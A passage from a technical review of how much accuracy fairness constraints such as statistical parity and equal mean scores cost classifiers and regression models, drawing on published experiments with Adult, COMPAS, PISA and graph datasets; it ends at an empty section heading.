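Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, found the exact minimum error under parity for any number of groups, when the classifier may use group membership and break ties at random. For yes-or-no decisions, the best classifier accepts the same share of each group, taking the highest scorers, with the share chosen to minimize overall errors.

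If outcomes are fully predictable, the error is the average distance between r and the groups' base rates, weighted by group size. The best r is then the weighted median of the base rates, whereas for squared error the best common score was their weighted mean. For the three PISA groups, the median is the middle group's 54.48%, and parity would lower a perfect predictor's accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. The loss for a real model can't be calculated from group averages alone, because it depends on how many students have scores near the cut-off.

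Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, cover several groups with or without group membership as an input, and allow a limited gap. For selection rates, their cut-off simplifies to

1/2 + Σₖ λₖ · [P(k | x)/pₖ − 1],

where P(k | x) is the probability that someone with inputs x belongs to group k. Each group has its own charge λₖ, which may be negative. The charge counts for more when a person's inputs make membership of that group likelier than its population share. With two groups, this reduces to Menon and Williamson's formula. If the classifier knows the group, it again gives one cut-off per group.

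This method limits the distance between each group's selection rate and the overall rate, so two groups can differ by up to twice the limit. Yang and colleagues tested it on Adult and on the COMPAS reoffending data, including with four groups formed from gender and race. The method had a better trade-off than two existing methods in most cases, particularly when the classifier couldn't use group membership. On the smaller COMPAS dataset, the results with and without group membership differed more, probably because the probabilities were harder to estimate.

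For two groups, Sharma and colleagues estimate the whole frontier using only each person's group and probability of a positive outcome. They choose a value of λ, calculate the two cut-offs, and use the probabilities to work out the expected error rate and selection gap. They trace the frontier by searching over λ. On artificial data, an image dataset and Adult, the estimated minimum error was below that of every fair training method they compared, except one that calculates a different lower limit. Several methods had more error than the minimum even without a fairness requirement, so part of the accuracy they appear to lose to fairness is due to weaknesses in the methods. On Adult, however, the probabilities came from a logistic regression, so the quality of the estimated frontier depends on that model.

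### When places are limited

The classifiers above can change how many people they accept, which a university with 40 places can't do. *Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) holds the number of places fixed, so every extra place for one group must come from another.

Suppose 50 wealthy and 50 poor students apply for 40 places, and the 40 highest scorers are 30 wealthy and 10 poor students. Parity requires 20 from each group, so ten wealthy students lose a place and ten poor students gain one. If those who lose a place have a 70% chance of passing on average, and those who gain one have a 60% chance, the university expects one fewer admitted student to pass. Precision, here the share of admitted students who pass, falls by 2.5 points. Accuracy across all 100 applicants falls by 2 points, because the university also rejects one more student who would have passed.

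In general, the share of applicants who lose a place is p(1 − p) times the original gap in selection rates, where p is one group's share of applicants. Closing a 20-point gap moves 5% of applicants out and 5% in if the groups are equal in size, but only 1.8% each way if one group is 10% of applicants. The overall loss of accuracy is therefore usually smaller when the disadvantaged group is small.

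The loss of accuracy also depends on the number of places. If nobody or everybody gets a place, parity doesn't reduce accuracy. Goethals and colleagues argue that the accuracy lost can't exceed the share of people who lose a place, but each swap changes two decisions, so the correct limit is twice that share. If only 1% of applicants get a place, accuracy can fall by at most 2 points. Precision can still fall sharply, so it is a better measure when places are scarce.

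They tested this on six datasets by accepting the same top share of each group, and averaged the loss over selection rates from 1% to 100%:

| Data and attribute | Outcome gap | Disadvantaged group's share | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 19.5 points | 33% | 1.1 points |
| COMPAS, race | 24.6 points | 60% | 1.7 points |
| Dutch census, gender | 29.9 points | 50% | 2.6 points |
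| Law school, race | 19.8 points | 16% | 0.7 points |
| CelebA photographs, gender | 29.8 points | 39% | 2.6 points |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin colour | 4.0 points | 32% | 0.0 points |

The Adult and law school datasets have almost the same outcome gap, but the law school dataset has a smaller disadvantaged group and a smaller average loss in precision. The loss varies widely with the selection rate. It was greatest at low rates on four of the datasets, at medium rates on the Dutch data, and at high rates on the law school data, where 89% of students pass the bar exam.

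Goethals and colleagues altered the Adult data one feature at a time to separate the causes of the loss in precision. The loss shrank when they reduced the outcome gap, removed some members of the disadvantaged group or added noise to everyone's inputs. A noisier model distinguishes less well between the people who lose places and those who gain them, so swapping them reduces precision less. Adding noise only to the disadvantaged group's inputs increased the loss, because the model could no longer identify which of the group's members to accept.

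An institution can also add places instead of moving them. In the university example, 20 more places for poor students would give both groups a 60% admission rate without taking a place from anyone.

### Equal mean scores and accuracy

These results about cut-offs and places all concern selection rates. Kim and colleagues list equal mean scores as a separate criterion, which can affect accuracy very differently. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another have positive outcomes, and a model can identify them perfectly. It could give the first group scores of 0.7 for positives and 0.2 for negatives, and the second group 0.8 and 0.3. Both means are 0.5, and a cut-off at 0.5 still classifies everyone correctly. Equal mean scores therefore don't reduce accuracy here, while equal selection rates would reduce it by at least 10 percentage points if the groups are equal in size.

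A penalty on differences in mean scores can also reduce accuracy more than equal selection rates would. In the second admissions example, closing the gap in mean scores lowered accuracy by 7 points and overshot equal selection rates, so that the college admitted four poor applicants and only two wealthy ones. Admitting three from each group would have lowered accuracy by 4.2 points.

Zhao and Gordon's bound does apply to mean scores when error is measured as the absolute difference between outcome and score, because the proof needs only the group averages. If wealthy and poor students in the PISA data have equal mean scores, the two groups' average absolute errors must sum to at least 0.17. The bound also applies to an institution's decisions if it makes each one at random, with the score as the probability of acceptance, because the expected error rate then equals the average absolute error.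 It does not apply to decisions made with a fixed cut-off, as the example with perfect predictions shows.

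## Measured costs across datasets

The formulas for squared error and accuracy give the loss that parity itself requires. The loss measured in an experiment also includes the effects of chance and any weakness in the training method.

### Income and reoffending

Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, tested a penalty on average predictions for cases where nobody has recorded people's groups, for example because privacy rules forbid it. Their method for yes-or-no outcomes has three steps:

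1. Estimate the probability that each person belongs to each group, using related inputs such as age and marital status.
2. Subtract from every input the part that these probabilities predict.
3. Train a logistic regression on the adjusted inputs and the estimated probabilities, with a penalty on the association between the probabilities and the model's scores.

If the group probabilities were all 0 or 1, the penalty for two groups would be

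√2 · λ · n · p(1 − p) · |m₁ − m₀|,

where n is the number of people. This is the absolute-value penalty on the mean gap, multiplied by a constant.

They used 45,221 records from the Adult census data, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and 11,750 COMPAS criminal records, with race as the attribute. Each result below is an average over five random splits, with 70% of the records for training and 30% for testing:

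| Method | Adult, accuracy | Adult, gap | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 85.6% | 0.089 | 68.1% | 0.171 |
| Constraint using the true groups | 84.5% | 0.058 | 67.4% | 0.122 |
| Lin and Booth's penalty, λ = 0.3 | 83.7% | 0.058 | 67.8% | 0.132 |
| FairRF, original figures | 83.2% | 0.066 | 66.1% | 0.143 |
| FairRF, repeated by Lin and Booth | 84.6% | 0.075 | 67.6% | 0.135 |
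| Adversarial reweighting | 86.1% | 0.141 | 67.2% | 0.286 |
| Removing the related inputs | 80.1% | 0.071 | 59.5% | 0.185 |
| Adding artificial examples (KSMOTE) | 56.0% | 0.120 | 60.1% | 0.151 |

The constraint that uses the true groups gives the clearest estimate of how much accuracy is lost. On Adult, it lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and reduced the gap by 35%. On COMPAS, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and reduced the gap by 29%. Most of the gap remained on both datasets, so closing it entirely could lower accuracy considerably more.

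Lin and Booth write that on Adult their method brings the gap near zero, an improvement of about 50%, while lowering accuracy by about 1%. In their results, however, the gap fell by only 35%, and accuracy was 1.9 points lower than without a fairness term. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across splits, so five splits are too few to establish whether the method reduced accuracy.

The gap column also combines two measures. One is the usual difference between groups' rates of positive predictions, and the other is a "mean distance", a weighted difference between the averages of the estimated groups. Lin and Booth appear to use mean distance for their own method, so that method's gap may not be comparable with the others.

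The estimated groups are inaccurate. The AUC for identifying the true group was 0.70 on Adult, 0.62 on COMPAS, and 0.57 on a third dataset of 452 heart patients, where the attribute was gender. When groups are estimated this poorly, a penalty can close the gap between the estimated groups and still leave much of the gap between men and women.

Removing the related inputs did much worse than penalising the gap. It lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on Adult and 8.6 on COMPAS, and the gap on COMPAS grew slightly. The related inputs help predict the outcome, and the remaining inputs still carry information about the group.

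Lin and Booth also found that on the Adult, COMPAS and heart datasets, the mean distance fell and the error rate rose as λ increased.

### Removing the gap exactly

A penalty with a moderate weight leaves part of the gap in place, so results obtained with one don't show the cost of full mean parity. *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) removed the gap entirely, using graph neural networks, which make predictions about people in a network partly from information about their neighbours. Because people often connect with others of the same gender or race, averaging over neighbours can push the groups' predictions further apart.

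Their starting point is an existing model, APPNP. It first computes a list of numbers for each person from that person's own inputs, then repeatedly blends each list with the neighbours' lists. FairProp adds a correction after every blending step:

new list = old list + overall average − average of the person's group.

All groups then have the same average list. In regression, the final prediction is a linear function of the list, so the groups' average predictions are equal too. The correction has no weight to tune, but it requires knowing everyone's group, including the groups of the people whose outcomes the model predicts.

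Kariotakis and Konar ran each experiment 20 times. GermanCredit links loan applicants with similar characteristics, and the model predicts a credit score. Pokec is a Slovak social network, here split into two regions, and the model predicts how much of their profile users have filled in. Gender is the sensitive attribute in all three:

| Data | People | Mean absolute error, APPNP | Mean absolute error, FairProp | Mean gap, APPNP | Mean gap, FairProp |
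|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermanCredit | 1,000 | 0.404 | 0.481 | 0.089 | 0 |
| Pokec-z | 67,796 | 0.199 | 0.200 | 0.091 | 0 |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.152 | 0 |

On the two Pokec datasets, full mean parity reduced accuracy by almost nothing, even though Pokec-n had the largest gap of the three datasets. Shifting all of a group's scores by a small amount moves some closer to the outcomes and others further away, and these effects nearly cancel when individual errors are large compared with the shift.

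On GermanCredit the error rose by 19%, and mean parity can't account for all of it. Shifting each gender's APPNP scores to a common average would have moved the scores by an average of 2p(1 − p) times the gap, or at most 0.045. The mean absolute error can't rise by more than the average shift, but with FairProp it rose by 0.077, so at least 0.03 of the increase came from the way FairProp removes the gap. Allowing a small difference between the group averages inside the network reduced the error from 0.481 to 0.448.

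They also tested yes-or-no predictions. The gaps are differences in the rate of positive decisions, in percentage points:

| Data and attribute | Accuracy, APPNP | Accuracy, FairProp | Gap, APPNP | Gap, FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, age | 80.9% | 80.8% | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Reoffending, race | 67.1% | 66.8% | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Pokec-z, gender | 67.6% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Pokec-n, gender | 67.7% | 67.3% | 6.6 | 0.2 |

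Accuracy fell by no more than 0.4 points. The most striking result was on the reoffending data, where FairProp closed about 15 points of the gap and accuracy fell by 0.3 points. The other 3.5 points of the gap remain because equal average predictions don't guarantee equal selection rates.

A third set of experiments predicted citations between academic papers. The results are less informative about people because the "sensitive attribute" is whether a paper's topic has an odd or even number, a convention in this field. FairProp lowered AUC by 0.010 to 0.015 and nearly eliminated the gap between predictions for pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups. Kariotakis and Konar also tried penalising the variance within each group, but this brought the gap to zero only when the penalty was so strong that AUC collapsed.

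### Searching for the most accurate fair model

Some of the measured loss in accuracy may occur because training doesn't find the best model that satisfies the fairness limit. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (*Fair and Accurate Regression*, 2024) tried to find that model directly. Their limit applies to whole score distributions, not averages. At each threshold in a grid, they compare the shares of the protected group and of the whole population that score above it, then take the largest difference.

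This measure gives smaller numbers than a comparison between the two groups, because the whole population includes the protected group. If that group's share of the population is p, the measure equals (1 − p) times the gap between the groups. If p is a quarter, a value of 0.07 means a gap of about 0.09.

An exact search has to track whether each person is above or below each threshold, which quickly becomes unmanageable. On artificial datasets of 15 to 100 people, a standard formulation ran for 43 minutes on average, and when it stopped, its best solution could have been 37% worse than the optimum. A stronger formulation reduced these figures to 22 minutes and 5%. The search generally became harder as the weight on fairness increased.

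For larger datasets, Deza and colleagues therefore solve a convex approximation, which took a quarter of a second on the artificial data. They compared it with the method from *Fair Regression* (2019), which solves a series of classification problems and picks one of the resulting models at random for each prediction. They measured each method's effect on accuracy as the percentage increase in loss over a model with no fairness limit.

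The approximation did at least about as well on test data. Its advantage was clearest on the US crime data, where it also took about 5 seconds instead of 191. On law students' grades the two were closer, and the approximation couldn't reduce unfairness below a certain level. Adjusting its coefficients one at a time removed that limit and gave better accuracy at the same level of unfairness, but took about ten minutes instead of one on the full set of 20,649 students.

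The random choice between models complicates the comparison. Deza and colleagues found that the older method gave high probability to accurate but less fair models and low probability to fair but inaccurate ones. Its average accuracy and average fairness can both look good even though no single model is both accurate and fair. The outcome for the person being scored can depend on which model the method randomly picks.

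They also found that enforcing parity at a single cut-off can fail on new data. The trained model tended to place many people's scores almost exactly at the cut-off, so tiny differences in the inputs could reverse decisions. This problem was smaller in models trained with a penalty on the gap in averages, because that penalty favors scores far from the cut-off. But in a small artificial example, the same penalty produced a model that nearly ignored its inputs. Requiring parity at up to 15 cut-offs around the real one worked better than either method. On 1,000 photographs from CelebA, this version did about as well on test data as an exact solution for the single cut-off, which had been the best method on the training data.

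### The price of fairness

Percentage increases in loss make it possible to compare datasets whose outcomes have different units. Berk and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind, the price of fairness. As a ratio, it is

price(α) = (lowest loss of any model with at most α times the original unfairness) / (loss of the unconstrained model).

The original unfairness is that of the unconstrained model, so α = 1 gives a price of 1. A price of 1.1 at α = 0.5 means that halving the unfairness raises the loss by 10%.

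If the model may use group membership and unfairness is the variance of the group means, the earlier formulas give the lowest possible price in squared error:

price(α) = 1 + (1 − √α)² · V / L*,

where V is the between-group variance of average outcomes and L* is the squared error of the best unconstrained predictor. For the Australian PISA students, V is 0.0037. If the best predictor explained a quarter of the variance in answers, L* would be 0.185 and full mean parity would have a price of 1.02. The same V would produce a higher price if answers were easier to predict, since L* would be smaller.

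Berk and colleagues measured the price on six datasets:

| Data | What the model predicts | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Gender |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rate | Race |
| COMPAS | Violent reoffending within two years | Race |
| Default | Missed credit card payments in Taiwan | Gender |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | Gender |
| Sentencing | Length of sentence | Gender |

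They used linear regression for crime rates and sentences, and logistic regression for the rest. For each λ, they used cross-validation to choose the strength of an ordinary penalty on large coefficients. They evaluated the models by ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set.

Berk and colleagues found that the curves of loss against unfairness had broadly similar shapes, but the amount of accuracy lost varied so much across datasets that they warn against general rules. Their individual penalty usually reduced accuracy more than their group penalty, though neither result measures the accuracy lost to mean parity.

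They were surprised that training a separate model for each group generally did little to lower the price of fairness. The theoretical advantage of using group membership was probably hard to see for two reasons. First, separate models can reduce the loss both with and without the fairness requirement, so the ratio of the two losses changes little if each type of model is compared with its own unconstrained version. Second, each separate model has less data to learn from. The crime data have 128 inputs but only 227 communities in the minority group, so a model trained on that group alone can easily fit noise.

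Berk and colleagues also write that demanding fairness always reduces accuracy. On the training data, restricting a model either raises the lowest possible loss or leaves it unchanged. But accuracy on new data needn't fall, because a penalty can also stop a model from fitting noise.

Chzhen and colleagues used a different comparison to test their method of averaging scores at each rank. They report that the relative increase in error was smaller than the relative gain in fairness. This is a weak test, because a method that removes all unfairness achieves a relative gain of 100% and so passes unless the error doubles. In the PISA example, full mean parity would raise the squared error by 2%. A method that raised it by 20%, ten times as much as necessary, would still pass easily.

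### Comparing methods

The largest differences in the tables often have little to do with fairness. Kariotakis and Konar compared FairProp with fair versions of many other networks. On Pokec-n, FairGAT had a gap of 2.3 points and an accuracy of 68.6%, compared with 67.7% for APPNP with no fairness correction. FairGAT is built on a different network, so this result doesn't show that fairness improved accuracy. In the regression tests, several methods designed for classification had about three times APPNP's error on Pokec, probably because they adapted badly to the new task. A comparison isolates a penalty's effect on accuracy only if the model, inputs and training are otherwise the same, as they were when Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty from PSCRF.

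The same method can give different results when different researchers run it. In Lin and Booth's table, the two sets of figures for FairRF differ by 1.4 points of accuracy on Adult and 1.5 on COMPAS. Both differences are larger than the loss in accuracy from the constraint that used the true groups.

Datasets with the same name can also differ. Without a fairness term, the gap between men and women on Adult was 8.9 points in Lin and Booth's table, 16.5 in the experiments with the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty, and 18.9 in Zhao and Gordon's paper. Lin and Booth used 11,750 COMPAS records, while Berk and colleagues used 3,373 and predicted only violent reoffending. COMPAS costs from different papers therefore can't be compared directly.

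A single value of λ can also give a misleading ranking. On Adult, Lin and Booth's reproduction of FairRF was more accurate than their own method but had a larger gap. A slightly different λ might have made either method better on both measures, so a fair comparison needs each method's whole curve of accuracy against gap. Tuning effort also affects the comparison. Kariotakis and Konar varied the blending strength by dataset for FairProp and APPNP, but ran the competing methods with their published settings where available.

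One way to judge a single result is to compare it with a lottery. Suppose an institution uses the ordinary Adult model for a random 80% of people and predicts a low income for everyone else. The gap falls by a fifth, from 0.089 to 0.071, and accuracy would be about 83.5%, since about three-quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes. Removing the related inputs gave the same gap with only 80.1% accuracy, which is worse than the lottery. The constraint that used the true groups reached a gap of 0.058 with 84.5% accuracy, which is better than the roughly 82% accuracy of a lottery with the same gap.

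KSMOTE's accuracy on Adult is 56%, far below that of predicting a low income for everyone. No limit on the gap between groups' average predictions can explain this result, because that constant prediction has a gap of zero.

Small test sets make measurements of both accuracy and fairness uncertain. Deza and colleagues tested on 500 of their 1,000 photographs. If about 300 of these showed one sex and 200 the other, the measured difference in selection rates would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, even for a model whose true selection rate was 50% in both groups. The largest gap over all cut-offs is even less reliable, because chance can only increase it when the true gap is zero. Two groups of these sizes with identical score distributions would show a largest gap of about 8 points on average. A reported gap of 3 or 4 points may therefore be due only to which photographs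 were in the test set.

Repeating the experiment with new random splits helps detect unstable training. FairGNN, another of the methods that Kariotakis and Konar tested, had an average error of 1.8 on Pokec-n with a standard deviation of 5.4, so it must have failed badly in at least one of the 20 runs. Reporting only one successful run would have hidden this. But new splits of the same records don't show how a model would perform in another year or another country.

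Accuracy at one cut-off can also hide a loss, as it did for the missed patients in the kidney disease study. Reporting squared error or log loss as well, preferably for each group, shows more clearly how the scores changed.

### What makes the cost high or low

Lin and Booth's simulations, which changed one feature at a time, help explain why the cost differs so much between datasets. In one simulation, the outcome depended on three yes-or-no inputs. The first was "yes" for 10% of one group and 40% of the other, and the third was equally common in both. When the outcome depended mainly on the first input, the error rate ranged from about 10% to 30% as λ rose from 0 to 3. When it depended mainly on the third, the error rate stayed between about 18% and 25%, because the penalty could reduce the influence of the inputs linked to the group without losing most of the information about the outcome.

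Another simulation shows how much accuracy can fall. The outcome depended mostly on one input whose average differed between the two groups by 6 units, and there was little random noise. Subtracting the group averages from the inputs cut the explained share of the variance in outcomes from about 97% to 13%. With a difference of 10 units, it fell from 99% to 5%. The loss in the first case matches the formula for V. V is 0.7 × 0.3 × 6² = 7.56, and the noise has a variance of only 0.25, so full mean parity multiplies the mean squared error by about 31.

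Among the PISA students, differences between wealth groups account for 1.5% of the variance in answers, and much of the rest is hard to predict. In the simulation, differences between groups account for about 84% of the variance in outcomes, and almost everything else is predictable. An institution can estimate V from its own records before training any fair model. Dividing V by the squared error of a good ordinary model gives a rough forecast of the percentage increase in squared error from full mean parity, provided the model may use group membership.

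If the model may not use the group as an input, the forecast also has to account for how well the other inputs reveal the group. Automatic selection of inputs can reduce accuracy further. In another of Lin and Booth's simulations, when the groups differed strongly, a selection procedure chose an irrelevant input that was closely tied to the group in about half of the runs, and including it raised the error.

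For yes-or-no decisions, V is a weaker guide to the loss of accuracy, which also depends on how many scores lie near the cut-off. The reoffending data in the FairProp study had by far the largest gap in decisions, yet closing most of it changed accuracy by only 0.3 points. APPNP was right about only two-thirds of these defendants, so many of its scores were probably near the cut-off, where reversing a decision loses little accuracy. A much more accurate model would have fewer scores near the cut-off, and closing the same gap could lower its accuracy by more.

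## Whether accuracy on recorded outcomes is the right yardstick

These experiments all measure the loss of accuracy by comparing predictions with recorded outcomes. Some researchers argue that a fairness penalty must lower accuracy, while others call this trade-off a myth. They often disagree because some mean accuracy in predicting the recorded outcomes, and others mean accuracy in predicting what those records are supposed to measure.

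### Why parity seems to require a loss

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, summarise the usual argument before disputing it. Fair models are only some of the models that training could choose, so the best of them can't be more accurate than the best model overall. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The fair models are a subset of the models available without the fairness requirement.
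2. Training finds the most accurate model in each set.
3. The model will serve the same population that supplied the training data.
4. The recorded outcomes are what the institution wants to predict.

If all four hold, the conclusion follows, but the loss in accuracy can be zero. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) prove in *Metrizing Fairness* that an unconstrained classifier can reach the highest possible accuracy and still satisfy statistical parity if the chance of a positive outcome, given a person's inputs, has the same distribution in both groups. Equal base rates aren't enough. In one of their examples, half of each group has a positive outcome, yet the most accurate classifier accepts 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Mean parity is less demanding, because with equal base rates the best scores that use group membership already have equal averages.

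The subset premise holds whenever both searches use the same inputs and the same kind of model. It fails, for example, between PSCRF and a plain student model, because PSCRF has extra inputs.

### Imperfect training and limited data

According to *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026), training with a penalty often produces a model that could serve one group better without serving any other group worse. In those cases, some of the measured loss of accuracy is avoidable.

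Ordinary training is imperfect too, because it fits noise in the data, and a penalty can reduce this. Suppose a model estimates each group's average from a sample. The true gap is d, and the estimated gap has a sampling variance of σ². If the model keeps a fraction r of the estimated gap, its expected squared error about the gap is

(1 − r)²d² + r²σ²,

which is smallest at r = d²/(d² + σ²). A variance penalty leaves r = 1/(1 + λ), so the best penalty weight is λ = σ²/d². A small enough penalty therefore helps on average, but closing the gap completely helps only if the true gap is smaller than the standard error of its estimate.

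The gap between wealthy and poor Australian students in the PISA data is 17 points. With 50 independent answers from each group, the best λ would be about 0.33. With 62,500 from each, roughly the number in the real data, it is about 0.0003. Full parity would improve on the raw estimates only with fewer than about 17 answers per group. Limited data can therefore justify a penalty in a small pilot study, but not in a dataset of this size.

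### Collecting more data instead

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, argue that when unfairness comes from small samples or missing variables, the remedy is more data and not a constraint. They study gaps in error rates, and split each group's expected error into three parts:

- noise, the error that even the best predictor makes with the available inputs;
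- bias, the error that arises because the model's typical prediction differs from the best one, for example because a linear model can't fit a curved relationship;
- variance, the error that comes from the accidents of one training sample.

More examples reduce variance, and a more flexible model can reduce bias. If the groups differ in noise, only new variables can reduce that difference. Without them, a model can equalise the groups' error rates only by adding bias or variance to the best predictor, which usually makes predictions worse for some people.

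On the Adult census data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut by 40% the difference between the shares of high-earning men and high-earning women that the model missed. The fitted curves suggest that about four points of difference would remain even with unlimited data. Among people in managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men, so finer job categories might reduce the difference. In a separate test on the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients, error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

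The advice to collect more data suits people who want equal errors across groups. More data won't generally close a gap between groups' average predictions, because an accurate model reproduces the gap in the recorded outcomes. Chen, Johansson and Sontag also leave biased records outside the scope of their work.

### Training data from the wrong population

A training sample may misrepresent the people the model will be used on. Wick and colleagues simulated this by making people with positive outcomes less likely to belong to the protected group in the training data, while leaving the test data unchanged. The ordinary classifier learned the false pattern and was unfair to the protected group.

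A penalty on the squared mean gap in the training data had the opposite fault and favoured the protected group. It raised that group's scores to make up for a difference that didn't exist in the test population, and accuracy fell. When Wick and colleagues instead applied the penalty to extra people from the right population whose outcomes were unknown, it kept selection rates nearly equal and improved accuracy.

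A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, called the method's assumption that these extra data are fair a critical limitation, and found it unclear how to obtain them. *How to be fair?* (2024) reinterprets the same experiments and concludes that reweighting the training data corrects selection bias but not biased outcomes, so the right remedy depends on what went wrong with the data.

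### When the records are biased

Real datasets rarely include an unbiased version of the outcome, so Wick and colleagues simulated one. In some experiments they generated inputs and true outcomes that were unrelated to the group, then added bias to the recorded outcomes. In others they treated the COMPAS reoffending records as true and then added bias to them. They removed some cases from the COMPAS test data so that both groups had the same true reoffending rate.

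The models with a penalty were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary model on the biased records, but they were more accurate on the true outcomes, and their advantage grew with the bias. When the COMPAS test data kept the original difference between groups, the penalty reduced accuracy when little bias was added and improved it only when the added bias was large.

For squared error, one can calculate how large the bias must be. Suppose the model may use group membership, the recorded outcome gap is d and the true gap is g. The best predictor of the records gets the true gap wrong by d − g. With full mean parity, the error in the gap is g instead. The rest of the true squared error stays the same, so parity changes it by

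p(1 − p) · [g² − (d − g)²] = p(1 − p) · d · (2g − d).

This is negative when g is less than half of d. Full mean parity therefore improves accuracy on the true outcomes if bias accounts for more than half of the recorded gap, and reduces it if bias accounts for less. If the true gap is zero, parity lowers the true squared error by the same amount that it raises the error on the records. If the true gap is smaller than the recorded one but not zero, the best penalty shrinks the gap in predictions to the true gap.

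### Which constraint recovers the truth

Equal average scores and equal selection rates can differ in how well they correct biased decisions. Rychener and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size, in which half of each group has a high value on some test:

| People | Recorded chance of success | True chance | Best decision on the records | Best decision with parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
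| Group 1, high value | 70% | 70% | Accept | Accept |
| Group 1, low value | 30% | 30% | Reject | Reject |
| Group 0, high value | 40% | 70% | Reject | Accept |
| Group 0, low value | 40% | 30% | Reject | Reject |

Equalizing selection rates raises the error rate on recorded outcomes from 35% to 40% but lowers it on true outcomes from 40% to 30%. Equalizing average scores changes neither error rate. Shifting both groups to their overall recorded average of 45% gives everyone in group 0 a score of 45%, which is still below the 50% cut-off, and no decision changes. Squared error on true outcomes falls by only 0.0025.

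Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, studied equal hit rates, which they call equal opportunity. They assume that the most accurate classifier selects the same share of both groups and has the same error rate in each, so base rates are equal too. The training data is then biased because some positive cases in the disadvantaged group are missing or recorded as negative. If this happens to most of that group's positive cases, ordinary training may produce a classifier that rejects the whole group.

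Requiring equal hit rates prevents this, because a model that rejects everyone in the disadvantaged group must also reject everyone in the larger group, which causes many more recorded errors. The best classifier still meets the requirement on the biased data, because the bias affects positive cases at random and so doesn't change the share of the remaining positives that this classifier accepts. If the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier's error rate is below a third, requiring equal hit rates recovers that classifier with unlimited data, however strong these two kinds of bias are. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and model, provided that the most accurate classifier is fair and robust.

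Requiring equal selection rates on the training data can rule out the correct classifier when positive cases are missing from one group. Suppose half of each group is suitable, but half of the suitable people in the disadvantaged group are missing from the data. The correct classifier then accepts a third of that group's remaining members and half of the other group, which violates the requirement.

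Blum and Stangl write that equal selection rates also fail when positive cases stay in the data with the wrong outcome, but this doesn't follow from their model. Changing outcomes removes nobody, so the correct classifier still selects equal shares. It has the fewest recorded errors among classifiers with equal selection rates if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r · [(1 − η)(1 − 2v) − η] > 0,

where r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, η is the best classifier's error rate and v is the share of that group's positives recorded as negative. This is the same condition that Blum and Stangl derive for equal hit rates. It also fits the results of Wick and colleagues, whose penalty on average predictions helped against wrongly recorded outcomes but overshot when the training sample was unrepresentative.

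These results come from theory and simulated bias. *ABCFair* (2024) used data on school performance that include both biased and unbiased outcomes. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased outcomes but more accurate on the unbiased ones. The methods with the better trade-off on the biased outcomes did worse on the unbiased ones.

Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that accuracy is always measured against an outcome somebody chose, such as a job candidate's similarity to current employees, which stands in for being a good employee. Cofone concludes that there can be no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. That seems right as a claim about all possible targets, but it doesn't show that a particular penalty moves scores towards a better target.

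### The case that the trade-off is real

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, argue that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict. They note that researchers who find no conflict often study other criteria, such as equal error rates, which a perfect predictor satisfies. A perfect predictor cannot give groups equal average predictions when their average outcomes differ.

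Their own criterion is causal. It removes the effect of the sensitive attribute on predictions, either directly or through other variables. Suppose half of all students are wealthy, and being wealthy adds 2 points to a test result directly. Each weekly hour of tuition adds 3 points, wealthy students get one hour more on average, and hours have a standard deviation of 2 within each group. The average squared error then rises as follows, if the model can adjust its constant term:

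| Requirement | Added squared error |
|---|---|
| No direct effect of wealth | 1 |
| No direct effect and no effect through tuition | 42.25 |
| Mean parity | 6.25 |

A linear model can remove the effect through tuition only by ignoring tuition. It then loses information about differences between students in the same group, which accounts for 36 of the 42.25 squared points. Mean parity keeps that information, so a causal criterion of this kind can reduce accuracy far more than closing the gap in averages does.

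Plečko and Bareinboim also predicted the salaries of US government employees from 2018 census data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. None of the fairness constraints lowered the prediction error. Removing the effect of gender that passes through family status, education and work raised the error most. Removing the direct effect added the least error relative to how much it reduced the gap between men's and women's average predictions. They found the same conflict between fairness and accuracy in COMPAS and in credit data.

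These findings are compatible with those of Wick and colleagues, because Plečko and Bareinboim measure error against recorded outcomes. If past salaries reflect discrimination, a prediction that departs from them may be closer to what the employee's work is worth. This matters in law because some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a large enough loss of accuracy as justification for a practice, and an employer who measures that loss against biased records will overstate it.

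But anyone who rejects the records has to show that the records are biased. Wick and colleagues say that their conclusions don't apply where their assumptions fail. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equal base rates only for some settings, such as offences that groups commit at similar rates but for which police arrest one group far more often. The claim that the groups offend at similar rates has to rest on evidence other than the arrest records.

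For the PISA students, full mean parity would improve accuracy only if bias accounted for more than 8.5 of the 17 points between wealthy and poor students. Unequal schooling doesn't count as bias of this kind if the aim is to predict the next answer, because a student who never learned the material will probably get it wrong. It may count if the aim is to predict what students could achieve with better teaching, but that requires a way to measure what they could achieve.

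### Who bears the loss

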